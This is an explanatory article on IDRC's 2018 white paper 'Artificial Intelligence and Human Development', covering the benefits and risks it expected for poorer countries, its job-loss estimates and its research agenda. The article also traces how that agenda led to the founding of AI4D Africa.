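# IDRC's 2018 White Paper "Artificial Intelligence and Human Development" and the Origin of AI4D Africa

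## The 2018 white paper: its authors, its purpose and the benefits it expected

*Artificial intelligence and human development* is a white paper by Matthew Smith and Sujaya Neupane on the potential benefits and harms of artificial intelligence (AI) in low- and middle-income countries, which they also call the Global South. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) published it in April 2018. IDRC is a state-owned (Crown) corporation that the Canadian Parliament created in 1970 to fund research in and for developing countries. In 2020, IDRC and Sida, the Swedish government's aid agency, launched AI4D Africa ("artificial intelligence for development"), a research programme whose official timeline begins with the white paper.

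Smith was a senior programme specialist at IDRC, and Neupane was a postdoctoral neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The UK's Department for International Development (DFID) paid for part of the research. Smith and Neupane thank Urs Gasser, Amar Ashar and their colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, for comments.

Interest in AI was high at the time. In 2017 Canada became the first country to announce a national AI strategy, according to IDRC's *Artificial intelligence for development*. That year the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also held a summit on AI for good. Smith and Neupane reprint a list of the uses it explored, including mapping poverty from space, predicting demand for water and tracking illegal fishing boats. They compare the enthusiasm for AI to earlier excitement about the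 internet and blockchain.

"Artificial Intelligence and Human Development" says there was "precious little empirical research" to guide anyone designing AI for poorer countries or regulating it there, and calls current thinking on the social effects speculative. Nobody could say with confidence how a poor country should use AI on its main problems, who should be held responsible for a machine's bad decision, or how many jobs automation would remove. The paper's purpose was to propose research that would fill this gap. It warns that most working applications were in rich countries and that few elsewhere offered lessons yet, so its chapter on benefits describes examples and does not try to measure the total benefit.

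### What the authors meant by AI

Smith and Neupane define AI as an area of computer science devoted to systems that people can teach, or that can learn from data, to make decisions and predictions within specific contexts. They distinguish what a system does (its behaviour) from how it does it (its technique). The behaviours they list are optimisation, pattern recognition, prediction, natural language processing and machine translation. The two main techniques are machine learning and expert systems.

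Two of their examples show why the separation is useful, since both are predictions but use different techniques. Three groups in Mexico and the United States used machine learning to predict which of Mexico's 2,457 counties were likely to contain hidden mass graves. They gave a program social and demographic data on each county, along with press reports of earlier finds, and it extracted the pattern. Researchers in Sweden modelled flood risk in Bangladesh with the techniques of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. Such a program typically has a store of "if … then" rules, a memory holding the facts of the case, and an inference engine that applies the rules to the facts.

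Machine learning needs data, and it works best on problems that reduce to numbers and have a clear right answer. An expert system can do without a large dataset, but somebody must already know how to do the task and must write that knowledge down. Smith and Neupane thought machine learning's dependence on data explained why AI had advanced quickly at games and image recognition but slowly at "understanding high-level concepts", though their remark about slow progress is now out of date.

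### Five areas of benefit

In **health**, the hope was that AI could stand in for scarce experts and spot outbreaks sooner. Punjab, in Pakistan, had a system in use for spotting outbreaks. After a dengue epidemic in 2011, the provincial government opened a telephone hotline, and researchers combined the calls with monitoring of online news to raise early warnings. Quinn, Frias-Martinez and Subramanian (2014), in *Computational Sustainability and Artificial Intelligence in the Developing World*, reported 117,470 recorded complaints and 1,500 field health workers with Android phones, but were still evaluating whether the containment work was effective.

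**Government services** is a loose category that ranges from translation to wildlife protection. South Africa had 11 official languages at the time, and a research centre there was working on machine translation to make public services accessible to more people. After Ecuador's 2016 earthquake, volunteers on the website Zooniverse checked each of 1,300 satellite images at least 20 times in two hours, while a machine-learning system weighted each volunteer's reliability. Rangers in Uganda and Malaysia had tested software that plans anti-poaching patrols.

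For **agriculture**, the white paper describes an expert system that ranked ways of reducing water loss in Palestine, and several tools from Makerere University in Uganda. The Makerere group had already deployed one of these, a phone-based survey of viral disease in cassava, a staple crop. Quinn and colleagues describe its users as survey workers with basic training. *Artificial intelligence and human development*, a later IDRC web summary with the same title as the white paper, instead states that farmers "have access to" such tools.

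In **education**, Smith and Neupane saw potential for low-cost personal tuition and cheaper teaching material. An Indian publisher of children's e-books, for example, was working with Google's translation tool to reach as many as 60 languages. The fifth area, **economy and business**, has the least evidence. Smith and Neupane cite a growth forecast from the consultancy PwC and describe companies and their products, but they don't measure what customers gained. MyBucks was using AI for credit scoring and fraud detection in at least nine African countries, a Nigerian chatbot let people pay bills through Facebook Messenger, and a South African start-up was still developing a phone-connected device to diagnose ear disease.

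### Three cases checked against the original studies

#### Malaria microscopy in Uganda

The best test for malaria is to look at a blood smear under a microscope, but much of Africa is short of people trained to do this. In Uganda, half of rural health facilities had a microscope but only 17% had a technician able to use one, according to Grand Challenges Canada, which funded the Makerere group's later work on the problem.

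Quinn and colleagues found that Makerere's software outperformed rapid tests for antigens, the parasite's own proteins. They separately mentioned that antibody tests tend to give many false positives. Smith and Neupane, citing their work, combine the two statements and write that the software outperformed antibody tests. The 2,703 images behind the result, from 133 patients in Kampala, are public as the *Quinn et al., 2014 Image Dataset*.

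Quinn, Nakasi and colleagues described a stronger version in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Microscopy-Based Point of Care Diagnostics* (2016), two years before the white paper. They designed a 3D-printed adapter that holds a phone to a microscope's eyepiece. Laboratory experts drew boxes around 7,245 parasites in 1,182 images. The researchers cut the images into small overlapping patches, trained a neural network on half of the data, and tested it on the other half, which had 261,345 patches, 11.3% of them with a parasite. The network's average precision was 0.97, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well a system ranks patches with parasites above those without.

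That is a very good score for patches, but it doesn't show how often a patient would get the right diagnosis. The system was still a prototype in 2018. Grand Challenges Canada reported that the team had not yet applied the work directly to diagnosing individuals, and clinical trials were to be the next stage.

It has since reached clinics under the name Ocular. Makerere University's *AI-Powered Ocular App Shows Promise in Malaria Diagnosis* describes a comparison of the app with human experts at four health facilities. The app took about 8 minutes 20 seconds for a full slide, while a trained microscopist typically takes 25 to 30 minutes. It did well on moderate and heavy infections but missed some light and early ones, especially at a health centre where slides were poorly stained. At one hospital it returned a count of zero for some slides that experts had graded positive.

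Apolitical, a network for public servants, gives a more favourable account in a case study written with AI assistance. It reports accuracy of up to 99%, equal to or better than that of experienced microscopists, and pilots in about 40 government health centres. The university's evaluation deserves more weight on accuracy because it names the sites and reports the failures. Those failures matter because rapid tests already miss infections when there are few parasites in the blood, which is one of the main reasons to use a microscope. The technician still confirms each result, and approval from Uganda's health ministry for national integration was pending when Apolitical wrote.

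#### Plant disease from photographs

Smith and Neupane describe a plant-disease classifier that researchers at Pennsylvania State University and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology built using more than 53,000 photographs. It recognised 14 crops and 26 diseases with "nearly 100% accuracy". Smith and Neupane add that farmers could use such a system in the field with photos from their phones.

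The original study does not support that last step. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained neural networks on part of a collection of 54,306 photographs and tested them on the rest. The photographs were sorted into 38 classes, each pairing a crop with a disease or with good health. The best accuracy was 99.35%, but every photograph showed a single leaf, face up, on a plain background. When the researchers tested a trained model on 121 photographs taken under other conditions, from online sources such as agricultural advisory services, accuracy fell to 31.4%. Random guessing would give 2.6%. Giving the model the name of the crop raised accuracy to 47.9%.

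The 31.4% appears in the study's abstract, one sentence after the 99.35%. Leaving it out changes the meaning of the example, because a farmer's photo of a plant in a field resembles the second set far more than the first. Even a model trained on only a fifth of the collection scored over 98% on the other four fifths. Mohanty and colleagues took this as a sign that their networks were not simply memorising, but one would also expect it if the photographs were all very much alike.

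They called the work a first step towards a phone-based system and said that they needed more varied images. In 2019 Hughes co-wrote a paper on a phone-based model for cassava disease, a much narrower task than covering 14 crops at once. *Plant Diseases recognition on images using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cites that paper.

#### Mindspark in India

Mindspark is tutoring software from the Indian company Educational Initiatives. It looks for patterns in a pupil's errors and picks the next lesson to suit. Smith and Neupane present it as an example of an intelligent tutoring system, which they say is typically an expert system containing one model each of the subject, the pupil's knowledge and teaching tactics.

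Here the evidence was good from the start. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2017), in *Disrupting Education?*, ran a lottery among middle-school pupils in urban India, with vouchers for an after-school Mindspark programme as the prize. Because chance alone decided who won, a later difference between winners and losers can be put down to the offer of a place. After four and a half months the winners scored 0.36 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.22 higher in Hindi. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. Effects in education trials are usually well below these.)

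It was unclear whether this would hold outside the trial. The treatment group had only 314 pupils, all from families that had volunteered, and they studied in dedicated centres at a cost of about 180 US dollars a year each. Two of the original researchers, Muralidharan and Singh, have since tested this in *Adapting for scale* (2025). They worked with the government of Rajasthan to put Mindspark into 40 public schools, with another 40 for comparison. About 6,500 pupils used it in place of a quarter to a half of their ordinary mathematics and Hindi lessons. After 18 months they were 0.22 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.20 ahead in Hindi.

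Over a comparable half year, the effect was about half that of the first trial, at under a quarter of the cost. Scores on the schools' own exams did not improve measurably. The researchers say this is because the software teaches pupils at their actual level, which for the average eighth-grader in mathematics was fourth grade, while the exams test eighth-grade work. In the third year, the project cut its computer-lab assistants from one per school to one for every three or four schools. Pupils then spent less time on the software and gained less, although the gain for a given amount of use held steady. The assistants seem to have helped mostly by keeping pupils on the software.

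By the 2024–25 school year, Mindspark was running in 2,217 government schools in 13 Indian states, with over 266,000 pupils. According to the Mona Foundation's *Educational Initiatives*, it also served 13,700 pupils in South Africa and Zambia in 2025, and a trial with 150,000 pupils is planned there. Of the three cases, only Mindspark has both a sound original result and wide use today. Access is still a constraint. Slides published by IT for Change (2025), an Indian non-profit, list poor internet connections, a lack of devices and inconsistent access for students among the obstacles in low-income regions.

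### Tutoring and translation since 2018

Smith and Neupane described AI as a set of separate tools. A virtual customer-service assistant, they wrote, needs voice recognition, language processing and a store of knowledge about the business, all of which somebody has to combine. They correctly expected such tools to become available as ready-made cloud services, but did not foresee how far one system would replace the separate tools. A large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, can translate a leaflet, explain a sum and mark an essay on request.

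For tutoring, this removes much of the labour of building the subject model. Developers no longer have to write out the knowledge for each course, and pupils can ask questions nobody anticipated. Mindspark also worked because it kept a reliable record of what each child could and could not yet do, which developers still have to add and test.

ConveGenius, a Delhi company that teaches school pupils through AI chatbots, has about 14 million monthly active users, according to *This Digital Platform is Using AI for Skill Development*, a page that the Indian government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, updated in July 2026. Google's *Powering India’s Next Generation with the Science of Learning* announced a grant of nearly 10 million dollars to Wadhwani AI, an Indian non-profit, to bring adaptive learning to 75 million students by December 2027, or about 13 cents a student. Mindspark in Rajasthan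 cost roughly 25 dollars per pupil in its cheapest year, including computers and staff, so the new plan presumably relies on devices and teachers that someone else pays for. User counts also don't measure learning. The Rajasthan result is for a particular program used in a supervised room during school hours, and it can't be assumed to hold for a chatbot on a family phone.

Translation has changed even more, though unevenly. In 2018 the Makerere researchers were still collecting source text for some of Uganda's dozens of languages. Smith and Neupane point out that machine translation could not begin without it. Apolitical reports that Makerere's health lab is now developing chatbots in Ugandan languages to explain how to prevent and treat malaria. A general-purpose model makes this software far cheaper to build. The model's quality in a given language still depends on how much text or speech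 people have collected in it, and for small languages that work remains largely local.

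## The risks the paper saw for poorer countries

Smith and Neupane expected AI to do more harm in the Global South than in rich countries, even where the technology was the same. Their argument begins with what poorer countries lacked before AI arrived.

### Missing foundations and the AI divide

The paper takes a central idea from the World Bank's *World Development Report* (2016), which is that a country needs "analogue" foundations (regulations, skills and institutions) as well as digital ones to share the gains from digital technology fairly. Smith and Neupane thought the analogue foundations were largely absent in many countries of the Global South, and that the digital ones were weak too. Phones and broadband had spread quickly since 2010, but poor and rural areas still had bad connections and produced little data. Smith and Neupane also thought that data over the next five years would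 most likely come from mobile phones and financial services, so people who used neither would hardly appear in it.

Governments also spent too little on science to develop local expertise, so their countries would have to import AI. The engineers who built it were generally unaware of its social effects, and the officials who had to regulate it had little idea how it worked. Smith and Neupane accepted that loose regulation had the advantage of letting people try things that stricter countries would block or delay, but thought it left the public with less protection.

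"Artificial Intelligence and Human Development" describes an "AI divide" between those who can design and deploy AI applications and those who cannot. The divide exists within countries as well as between them, because the people with AI skills were mostly white men in rich countries. Driverless cars are one of the paper's examples. Companies were designing and testing them on well-marked roads with orderly traffic, and the cars would probably do badly in places without either.

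Smith and Neupane illustrate the geographic divide with PwC's forecast that AI could add up to 15.7 trillion US dollars to the world economy in 2030. PwC expected 70% of the impact, or about 11 trillion dollars, to go to China and North America. It expected poorer countries to gain less because they would adopt AI much more slowly. Smith's later essay, *Excitement, concern, and hope for AI in the Global South*, puts the Global South's share at 11%, or about 1.7 trillion dollars, apparently excluding China. These are a consultancy's projections for business readers, so they are evidence of what people expected in 2017 rather than of how the gains have since been shared.

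The definition of the divide also combines the ability to design AI with the ability to deploy it, and the two have since become more separate. Deploying AI has become much easier because a small team can now build an application on a general-purpose model without training one. Designing the underlying models takes money and computing power that few organisations have, mostly in the United States and China. A programmer in Kampala may therefore be on the right side of the divide for deploying AI but not for designing it.

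### From bias to cybercrime

Smith and Neupane announce five risks and then discuss a sixth, cybercrime. They regard bias and opaque decisions as inherent in the technology, and the other risks as results of particular uses of it.

**Bias** can enter through design. Smith and Neupane reprint a count in which four of six digital assistants were female and none were male, while 74% of 77 AI characters in films were male. Bias can also enter through data, as some datasets leave people out. A dark-skinned researcher found that a face-recognition program could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. Other datasets are accurate but reflect an unfair society. In the United States, a program for estimating whether defendants would reoffend wrongly flagged black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

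Gaps in the data are the more obvious problem for poorer countries. A system trained in North America may give wrong results elsewhere, and without local data nobody can retrain it or even test it properly. A fairly harmless example is the plant-disease classifier that failed on photographs unlike its training set.

Opacity makes bias harder to challenge. A machine-learning system may store what it has learned in millions of numbers, and nobody can easily trace a decision back through them. A person who is denied a loan then has trouble showing that the reason was unfair, and a court has trouble deciding who is liable. Smith and Neupane list responses such as independent audits and court orders to publish code. They also mention a new European Union requirement that companies explain automated decisions, though critics thought its wording was too vague to have much effect.

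On **surveillance**, Smith and Neupane worried that AI makes it easy to search the data that states and companies already hold. Chinese police used face recognition to catch 25 suspects at a beer festival, including a man who had been on the run for ten years. They saw a public benefit in tracking criminals, but the same tool can be used to follow a political rival. Authoritarian governments in poorer countries had already bought powerful surveillance technology and used it against dissidents, and Smith and Neupane expected this to continue with better tools.

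**Political manipulation** relies on the same personal data. Social media companies sell access to very specific groups of users, which allows propagandists to tailor their messages. Most of the evidence is from the 2016 US election. By one estimate, bots wrote about a third of the tweets supporting Donald Trump and a fifth of those supporting Hillary Clinton during their first debate. The main example from a poorer country is Myanmar, where Smith and Neupane say Facebook arguably helped spread hatred of the Rohingya minority. They do not separate AI's role from that of the social network itself.

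On **cybercrime**, "Artificial Intelligence and Human Development" predicted that both attackers and defenders would use AI. Attacks would become cheaper, so more people would carry them out against more targets, and anyone without up-to-date protection would be in greater danger. Job loss, the remaining risk, has the most numbers behind it.

### How the risks were meant to combine

A diagram in the white paper links the risks to two outcomes, rising inequality and unstable societies, and the text explains most of the links. Biased systems repeat existing disadvantages, and the people they hurt have little say in how the systems are designed. Surveillance and misinformation weaken the freedoms that elections depend on. Job losses shrink the income tax base just as more people need government support, and many poorer countries already have little social protection. Smith and Neupane add that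 large numbers of unemployed young adults can be volatile, citing the Arab Spring as an example.

Job losses would probably reduce tax revenue less than one might expect, because many workers in the poorest countries have informal jobs and pay no income tax. When these workers lose their jobs, their households lose far more income than the government does.

Smith and Neupane say the pessimistic scenario rests on two assumptions. One is that AI's harms will spread faster and more widely than those of earlier technologies, because companies will build AI into many other products. The other is that conditions in poorer countries make these harms more likely.

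These assumptions partly conflict. Poor infrastructure and slow adoption would keep benefits away from a country, but they would also delay some of the harms, since a firm that hasn't adopted AI can't replace its workers with it. The scenario is more convincing for harms that need little local adoption, such as misinformation on social networks that people already use or cyberattacks from abroad.

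### Where the job-loss figures come from

Smith and Neupane warn that estimates of job loss vary widely. They cite one study that found 47% of jobs could be automated, another that found 9%, and a report that put the figure for Ethiopia at 85%. All three derive from judgements that Oxford researchers made in 2013 about 70 American occupations.

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations with help from machine-learning researchers. An occupation got a 1 if they thought existing technology could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then took nine ratings of each occupation from a US government database, covering things they thought were difficult for machines, such as working in cramped spaces, being original, persuading people and caring for them. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings and labels and used it to give each of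 702 occupations a score, *f*, which they converted into the probability that it could be automated, 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). Occupations with a probability above 0.7 counted as high risk, and these employed 47% of American workers.

Frey and Osborne trained the model on half of the labels, and it predicted the other half well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. This shows that their judgements were consistent, but not that they were right about the future. Frey and Osborne also wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and gave the period as an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". Smith and Neupane shorten this to 47% of jobs in 10 to 20 years, and don't mention that the study covered only the United States.

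The 9% comes from *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016). The share of jobs at high risk averaged 9% across 21 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. It was also 9% in the United States, so the choice of countries doesn't explain the gap.

Smith and Neupane attribute the lower figure to the many jobs that cannot be completely automated. This is only a partial explanation, because Frey and Osborne also tried to count only fully automatable occupations. But Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same score, while Arntz and colleagues used a survey of the tasks people do at work, which can differ a lot between two people with the same job title. Even in high-risk occupations, workers did some things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to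 face. Arntz and colleagues add that the 9% is not a forecast of job losses, since firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch tasks and new technology creates some jobs.

#### The 85% for Ethiopia

This is the weakest of the three figures. Smith and Neupane attribute it to "another report", which appears to be the Oxford Martin School's *Technology at Work v2.0* (2016), produced with the bank Citi. Millington (2017), in *How changes in technology and automation will affect the labour market*, traces the number to that report, which applied Frey and Osborne's method to World Bank data. According to a chart note published by Brookings (2017), the World Bank took the probabilities of automation for American occupations and weighted them by the number of people in each occupation in each country. This assumes that an Ethiopian farm worker does the same tasks as an American one.

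The estimate also covers only what is technically possible. The World Bank cautioned that low wages and slow adoption would moderate the effect, and published a second set of estimates, adjusted for how late earlier technologies had reached each country. The World Economic Forum's *Are robots really going to take your job?* (2016) points out that high labour costs, which poor countries don't have, are an important incentive to automate. Smith and Neupane leave out the adjustment, as does Smith in his later essay, where he cites the World Bank's estimate that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries could be affected.

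The World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, also used the 85% figure in a speech in October 2016, according to Devex's *What can developing countries do to prepare for the automation shift*. But the Oxford economist Stefan Dercon asked whether he was the only one who "could not believe it", as the Pathways Commission's *Stefan Dercon* records. Millington set out both the OECD criticism and the likely delay 14 months before the white paper appeared, writing for a research helpdesk that served DFID. DFID part-funded the white paper.

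#### Factories, wages and newer estimates

Smith and Neupane also worried that automation could stop poorer countries from growing richer by moving people from farms into factories, as many countries have done. This concern doesn't depend on the 85% figure. Millington reports that manufacturing's share of the economy in sub-Saharan Africa was already lower than in 1980. Modern AI can't have caused much of that decline, but it could make it harder to reverse. Smith and Neupane also say that companies were already moving factories back to Europe and North America. Millington found that this had created very few jobs there so far, and that garment-making, which employs many people in poorer countries, had seen little automation.

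Lukas Schlogl and Andy Sumner of King's College London expect people who lose farm and factory work to crowd into services and push down wages there, according to The People Space's *Workers in developing countries face uphill battle*. They think stagnant pay is more likely than mass unemployment. If so, Smith and Neupane's prediction of rising inequality could come true without the job losses they thought would help cause it.

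Newer estimates for generative AI, which produces text, images and code, reverse the country ranking. Human Resources Online, a trade publication, summarises a report that found 30% or more of jobs in the United States and France were exposed to generative AI, compared with about 10% or less in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Worldwide, about 17% of jobs were moderately exposed, meaning the technology would more likely assist the worker. About 8% were in exposure bands where automation is a real possibility.

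The two rankings can both be right, because Frey and Osborne included robots that do manual work, while generative AI mainly affects work done on a computer. Neither ranking measures how many jobs have been lost, but the newer one suggests that today's AI puts fewer Ethiopian jobs at risk than the 85% implied. The same report found that many people who could benefit from generative AI lack the digital infrastructure to use it, which is closer to Smith and Neupane's point about the AI divide than to their point about jobs.

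### Viewpoint, tone and scope

Smith and Neupane acknowledge that most of the white paper's examples of harm come from rich countries, but they argue that political and institutional conditions in poorer countries could make the same harms worse. This is plausible for surveillance, since courts and a free press do much to restrain the police. But the figure for Ethiopia shows that applying a result from the United States to a poorer country can also exaggerate a risk.

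"Artificial Intelligence and Human Development" extrapolates in one passage from computers, mobile phones and other technologies once promoted as the next big thing in development. In note 100, which belongs to that passage, its authors admit that working at a research funder in the Global North heavily influenced their view. They had relevant experience because IDRC had long funded research on such technologies, but it was a funder's experience rather than that of the people using them.

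Smith and Neupane call their outlook both "cautionary and hopeful" and a "gloomy prediction". They write that we should expect more inequality if we "continue blindly forward", but that a likely outcome is not inevitable. This is in effect a conditional forecast, and it is hard to test because almost any new law or research programme could count as a sign that the world had stopped going forward blindly.

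"Artificial Intelligence and Human Development" is most optimistic when it says that removing bias and opacity "may be mostly a technical fix". It cites new research on detecting bias in algorithms and expresses the hope that exposing this bias will start a wider discussion of the prejudices behind it. Its chapter on risks gives reasons to doubt that the fix is mostly technical. Software can rebalance a dataset, but it can't settle which differences between groups are unfair or who should decide what to build.

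Smith and Neupane discuss threats to humankind as a whole only in note 43, which cites a 2016 report by an expert panel convened at Stanford University. The panel saw "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Smith and Neupane then joke about a video game in which AI characters had invented super-weapons and begun hunting the players. Leaving these threats out of the main text fits a chapter on short- and medium-term risks. But the panel's statement was about imminent danger in 2016, so it is not a reason to omit them from a longer-term research agenda.

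### What Smith changed by 2022

Four years later, Smith returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and Development*, an encyclopedia entry written with Ruhiya Seward, a colleague at IDRC. Smith and Seward (2022) still treat bias, opacity and surveillance as major concerns. They report that police departments across the world were using real-time facial recognition in their daily work. This broadly fits the 2018 prediction, but they don't name a poorer country where it was happening. They give job loss a single line, without figures, and no longer list cybercrime.

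Energy use is a new concern. Smith and Seward cite an estimate that training GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020, had the same carbon footprint as driving a new car 703,808 kilometres, or about 18 times round the Earth. The estimate excludes the energy needed to run the model for its users.

Smith and Seward's other main addition is "AI snake oil", a term they take from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. They apply it to programs that predict social outcomes, such as who should get parole, a loan or a job interview. In 2018 the main complaint about such programs was that they were unfair. Smith and Seward add that current models had not been shown to make these predictions accurately enough, given how much a mistake can damage someone's life. A technical fix for bias would not be enough, because the program might still be too inaccurate to use.

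Smith and Seward's account of AI's limits has aged badly. They wrote that a model works only on the task it was trained for, that GPT-3 could play neither chess nor Go, and that adaptive, general intelligence was not yet relevant to development. ChatGPT came out four months later. A single model can now write software and prove new theorems without separate training for each. Smith and Seward had warned readers that parts of the entry might soon be "embarrassingly out of date".

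The White Paper also states that a trained model typically needs little computing power, so it can run on a phone without an internet connection. This is still true of small models, such as those that detect malaria parasites or cassava disease. But the most capable models run in large data centres, so a clinic that uses one needs a working internet connection and depends on the company that provides it.

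## The research agenda and the founding of AI4D Africa, 2018 to 2020

Smith and Neupane end the white paper with fifteen recommendations to limit these harms while helping poorer countries share in AI's benefits. They sort the recommendations into three layers: policy and regulation, applications, and infrastructure and skills. They call this grouping a "useful heuristic" because the layers overlap, and they say the list covers only the most pressing work.

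### The fifteen recommendations

| Layer | Subject | What Smith and Neupane ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and regulation | Baseline surveys | Record each country's AI policies, regulations, applications, open datasets and skills every year or two |
| | Regulatory models | Study rules for new uses such as predictive policing and chatbots, and find ones that weak institutions can manage |
| | Employment | Track how automation changes work, and study retraining and other ways of distributing income |
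| | Liability and redress | Establish who answers for a wrong or biased decision, and how the person harmed can get a remedy |
| | Human rights | Adapt impact assessments to AI so that projects respect privacy, equality and free expression |
| Applications | Building them | Invest in ethical, inclusive AI for health, education, food security and the environment |
| | Social impact | Find out which applications work, for whom, and who loses out |
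| | Bias testing | Test systems that affect people's well-being before release, and keep monitoring them |
| | Participatory design | Learn how to involve diverse groups in design, and publish data on who takes part |
| | Scaling | Study how to extend proven applications to new places and uses |
| Infrastructure and skills | Expertise in government | Build knowledge of AI in every branch and at every level, including regulators |
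| | Local capacity | Support centres of excellence, links with poor communities and cooperation between southern countries |
| | Training for women and marginalised groups | Develop and test low-cost ways of teaching AI skills |
| | Data and computing | Make tools and training data as freely available as possible, and support more diverse datasets |
| | Open AI (openness, not the company) | Study the benefits and risks of sharing AI resources, including the risks to privacy |

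Smith and Neupane give no budget or order of priority, and they rarely say who should do the work. Only the baseline surveys have a timetable.

The advice on scaling is the most developed. Smith and Neupane write that a successful pilot is very different from a programme that reaches a whole population, and that an application may have to change to suit a new setting, so they want researchers to learn why a pilot worked before anyone copies it. The later Mindspark trial in Rajasthan, with its finding about lab assistants, is a good example of such research.

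"Artificial Intelligence and Human Development" identifies six risks but makes no specific recommendation for two of them, political manipulation and cybercrime. The recommendation on human rights comes closest, but it is about assessing development projects rather than stopping propagandists or criminals.

Smith and Neupane also set three conditions for the research. It should be interdisciplinary, because many of the questions are partly social and partly technical. Researchers in the Global South should lead it and carry it out, which is probably the hardest condition for a foreign funder to meet. Finally, the research should produce findings that governments and development programmes can act on.

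Smith and Neupane propose, as one possible starting point, a global AI for Development fund to build up "AI centres of excellence" in the Global South. These centres would do research, advise governments, involve affected communities and work with similar centres elsewhere. Smith and Neupane want a global effort because data and online platforms cross borders, so no country could deal with the problems alone. They don't say how large the fund should be or who should pay into it.

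### What the agenda took from earlier reports

In note 105, Smith and Neupane list seven publications that they drew on for their recommendations. Two are from AI Now, a research group that studies AI's social effects. The others are a policy primer by the law professor Ryan Calo, evidence that Privacy International gave to a British parliamentary committee, the Stanford panel's report, a World Wide Web Foundation report on low- and middle-income countries, and a paper by Brundage and others on malicious uses of AI. The note applies to the whole list of recommendations, so readers can't tell from it which recommendation came from which publication.

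Much of the agenda would suit a rich country just as well, including the recommendations on bias testing, liability and employment. Smith and Neupane mainly added attention to conditions in poorer countries. They ask for rules that a government with few specialists could apply, warn against importing regulation directly from the Global North, and recommend low-cost training. Some of this may also have come from the World Wide Web Foundation, whose report is the only one of the seven with poorer countries in its title.

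Two recommendations have a clearer origin. Smith and Neupane thank Maroussia Levesque, one of the paper's reviewers, for the point about human rights. On openness they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but Smith had already co-edited a book on the subject, *Open Development*, which IDRC and MIT Press published in 2013.

### The map and the plan for a network

In August 2018, four months after the white paper, AI4D's *New research on Global South emerging areas in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) announced a map of organisations working on AI in the Global South. IDRC would now fund consultations and workshops to build a network of researchers in sub-Saharan Africa. Its partners were the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, a British charity, and the UNESCO Chair in AI at University College London. The two were closely connected through John Shawe-Taylor, who told AI4D in 2019 that he was a director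 of the charity and held the UNESCO chair.

The map covered 617 institutions in 33 countries, according to an OECD essay by Shawe-Taylor and Orlič, both of Knowledge 4 All. IDRC's library holds the map as a poster, *Emerging economies artificial intelligence ecosystem in the Global South* (2018). It shows close to 600 logos of start-ups, university laboratories, charities, think tanks and other institutions, arranged by region and sector.

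The map partly provided the baseline that Smith and Neupane wanted. They had complained that nobody had a systematic overview of AI activity in the Global South. But the map was a poster of logos, so it showed who was active but not what skills people had or which regulations applied, both of which were part of the recommendation. Since the map was ready by August, IDRC may have commissioned it before the white paper came out.

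In his essay on excitement, concern and hope, Smith presents the white paper as an attempt to find a way forward. He announces that IDRC will launch the African network, which will bring AI researchers together with social scientists, ethicists, policymakers and funders. He adds that IDRC is talking to other funders about an "AI for development" initiative.

Devex's *Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D)* describes a 12-month plan in which IDRC and Knowledge 4 All would develop the network, pilot surveys of AI capacity in governments and universities, and offer small grants for AI in the public interest. IDRC also wanted to establish a multi-donor fund, similar to the one Smith and Neupane had proposed, and was inviting a few interested funders to help design the global initiative.

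By then IDRC had also adopted the agenda's structure. Its early page about AI for development lists three aims: better policy and regulation, applications in the public interest, and infrastructure and skills. These are the white paper's three layers, in the same order and in similar words. The page's list of activities also begins with the white paper.

### The first grants

In 2019 IDRC funded Knowledge 4 All to establish the network. It also gave the charity a linked outreach grant, which ran from January 2019 to February 2021. Orlič, Shawe-Taylor and Siminyu (2021) report in *Outreach Programme to strengthen the AI4D Network* that they had planned a conference and a travel fund. The pandemic prevented both, so they spent the money on small projects and on data for African languages.

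They chose 11 projects from 109 applications. One team collected data for diagnosing poultry diseases, another worked on images of coral reefs, and a third tried to make a pneumonia detector run on low-powered devices. A separate fellowship supported 29 researchers who built datasets for nine African languages. The charity then used some of the datasets in public competitions. One competition, on judging the sentiment of Tunisian social media posts, attracted 539 data scientists, and accuracy reached 94%. In another, on sorting news from Malawi by topic, accuracy reached 64%.

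Each small project received only 5,000 to 8,000 US dollars, and the whole set of activities cost 500,000 Canadian dollars over three years. Shawe-Taylor and Orlič, assessing a scheme they had run themselves, argue that small, quick grants gave African researchers freedom to work with little bureaucracy. They took the model from PASCAL2, a European machine-learning network that ran from 2008 to 2013. The activities produced a lot of public data and code for their cost, but these would need further work before they could benefit a farmer or patient.

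Orlič and colleagues are also generous in counting a 2021 Wikimedia Foundation research award among the grant's achievements, for its efforts to support Masakhane, an online community that works on African languages. Although the grant may have helped, the award went to Masakhane and to a paper on machine translation for African languages, for work the community did.

The network also returned to the question of a baseline with *Artificial Intelligence Capacity in Sub-Saharan Africa*, in which Smith, Butcher and colleagues studied universities, governments and the wider AI community. The study was closer than the map to what the white paper had recommended, though it covered only one region. Orlič was a co-author, so the people behind the white paper and the map were by now working together.

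These early grants only partly met the condition on local research. African researchers built the datasets and ran many of the projects, but a charity in southern England managed the money.

### The Nairobi workshop and its roadmap

About sixty African and international experts met in Nairobi from 3 to 5 April 2019 to plan the network. IDRC, Sida, Knowledge 4 All and Strathmore University in Nairobi organised the meeting, so Sida was involved well over a year before the programme began. The participants included Tejumade Afonja, a software engineer and co-founder of the community group AI Saturdays Lagos, and Philip Apodo Oyier, who taught computer science at a Kenyan university.

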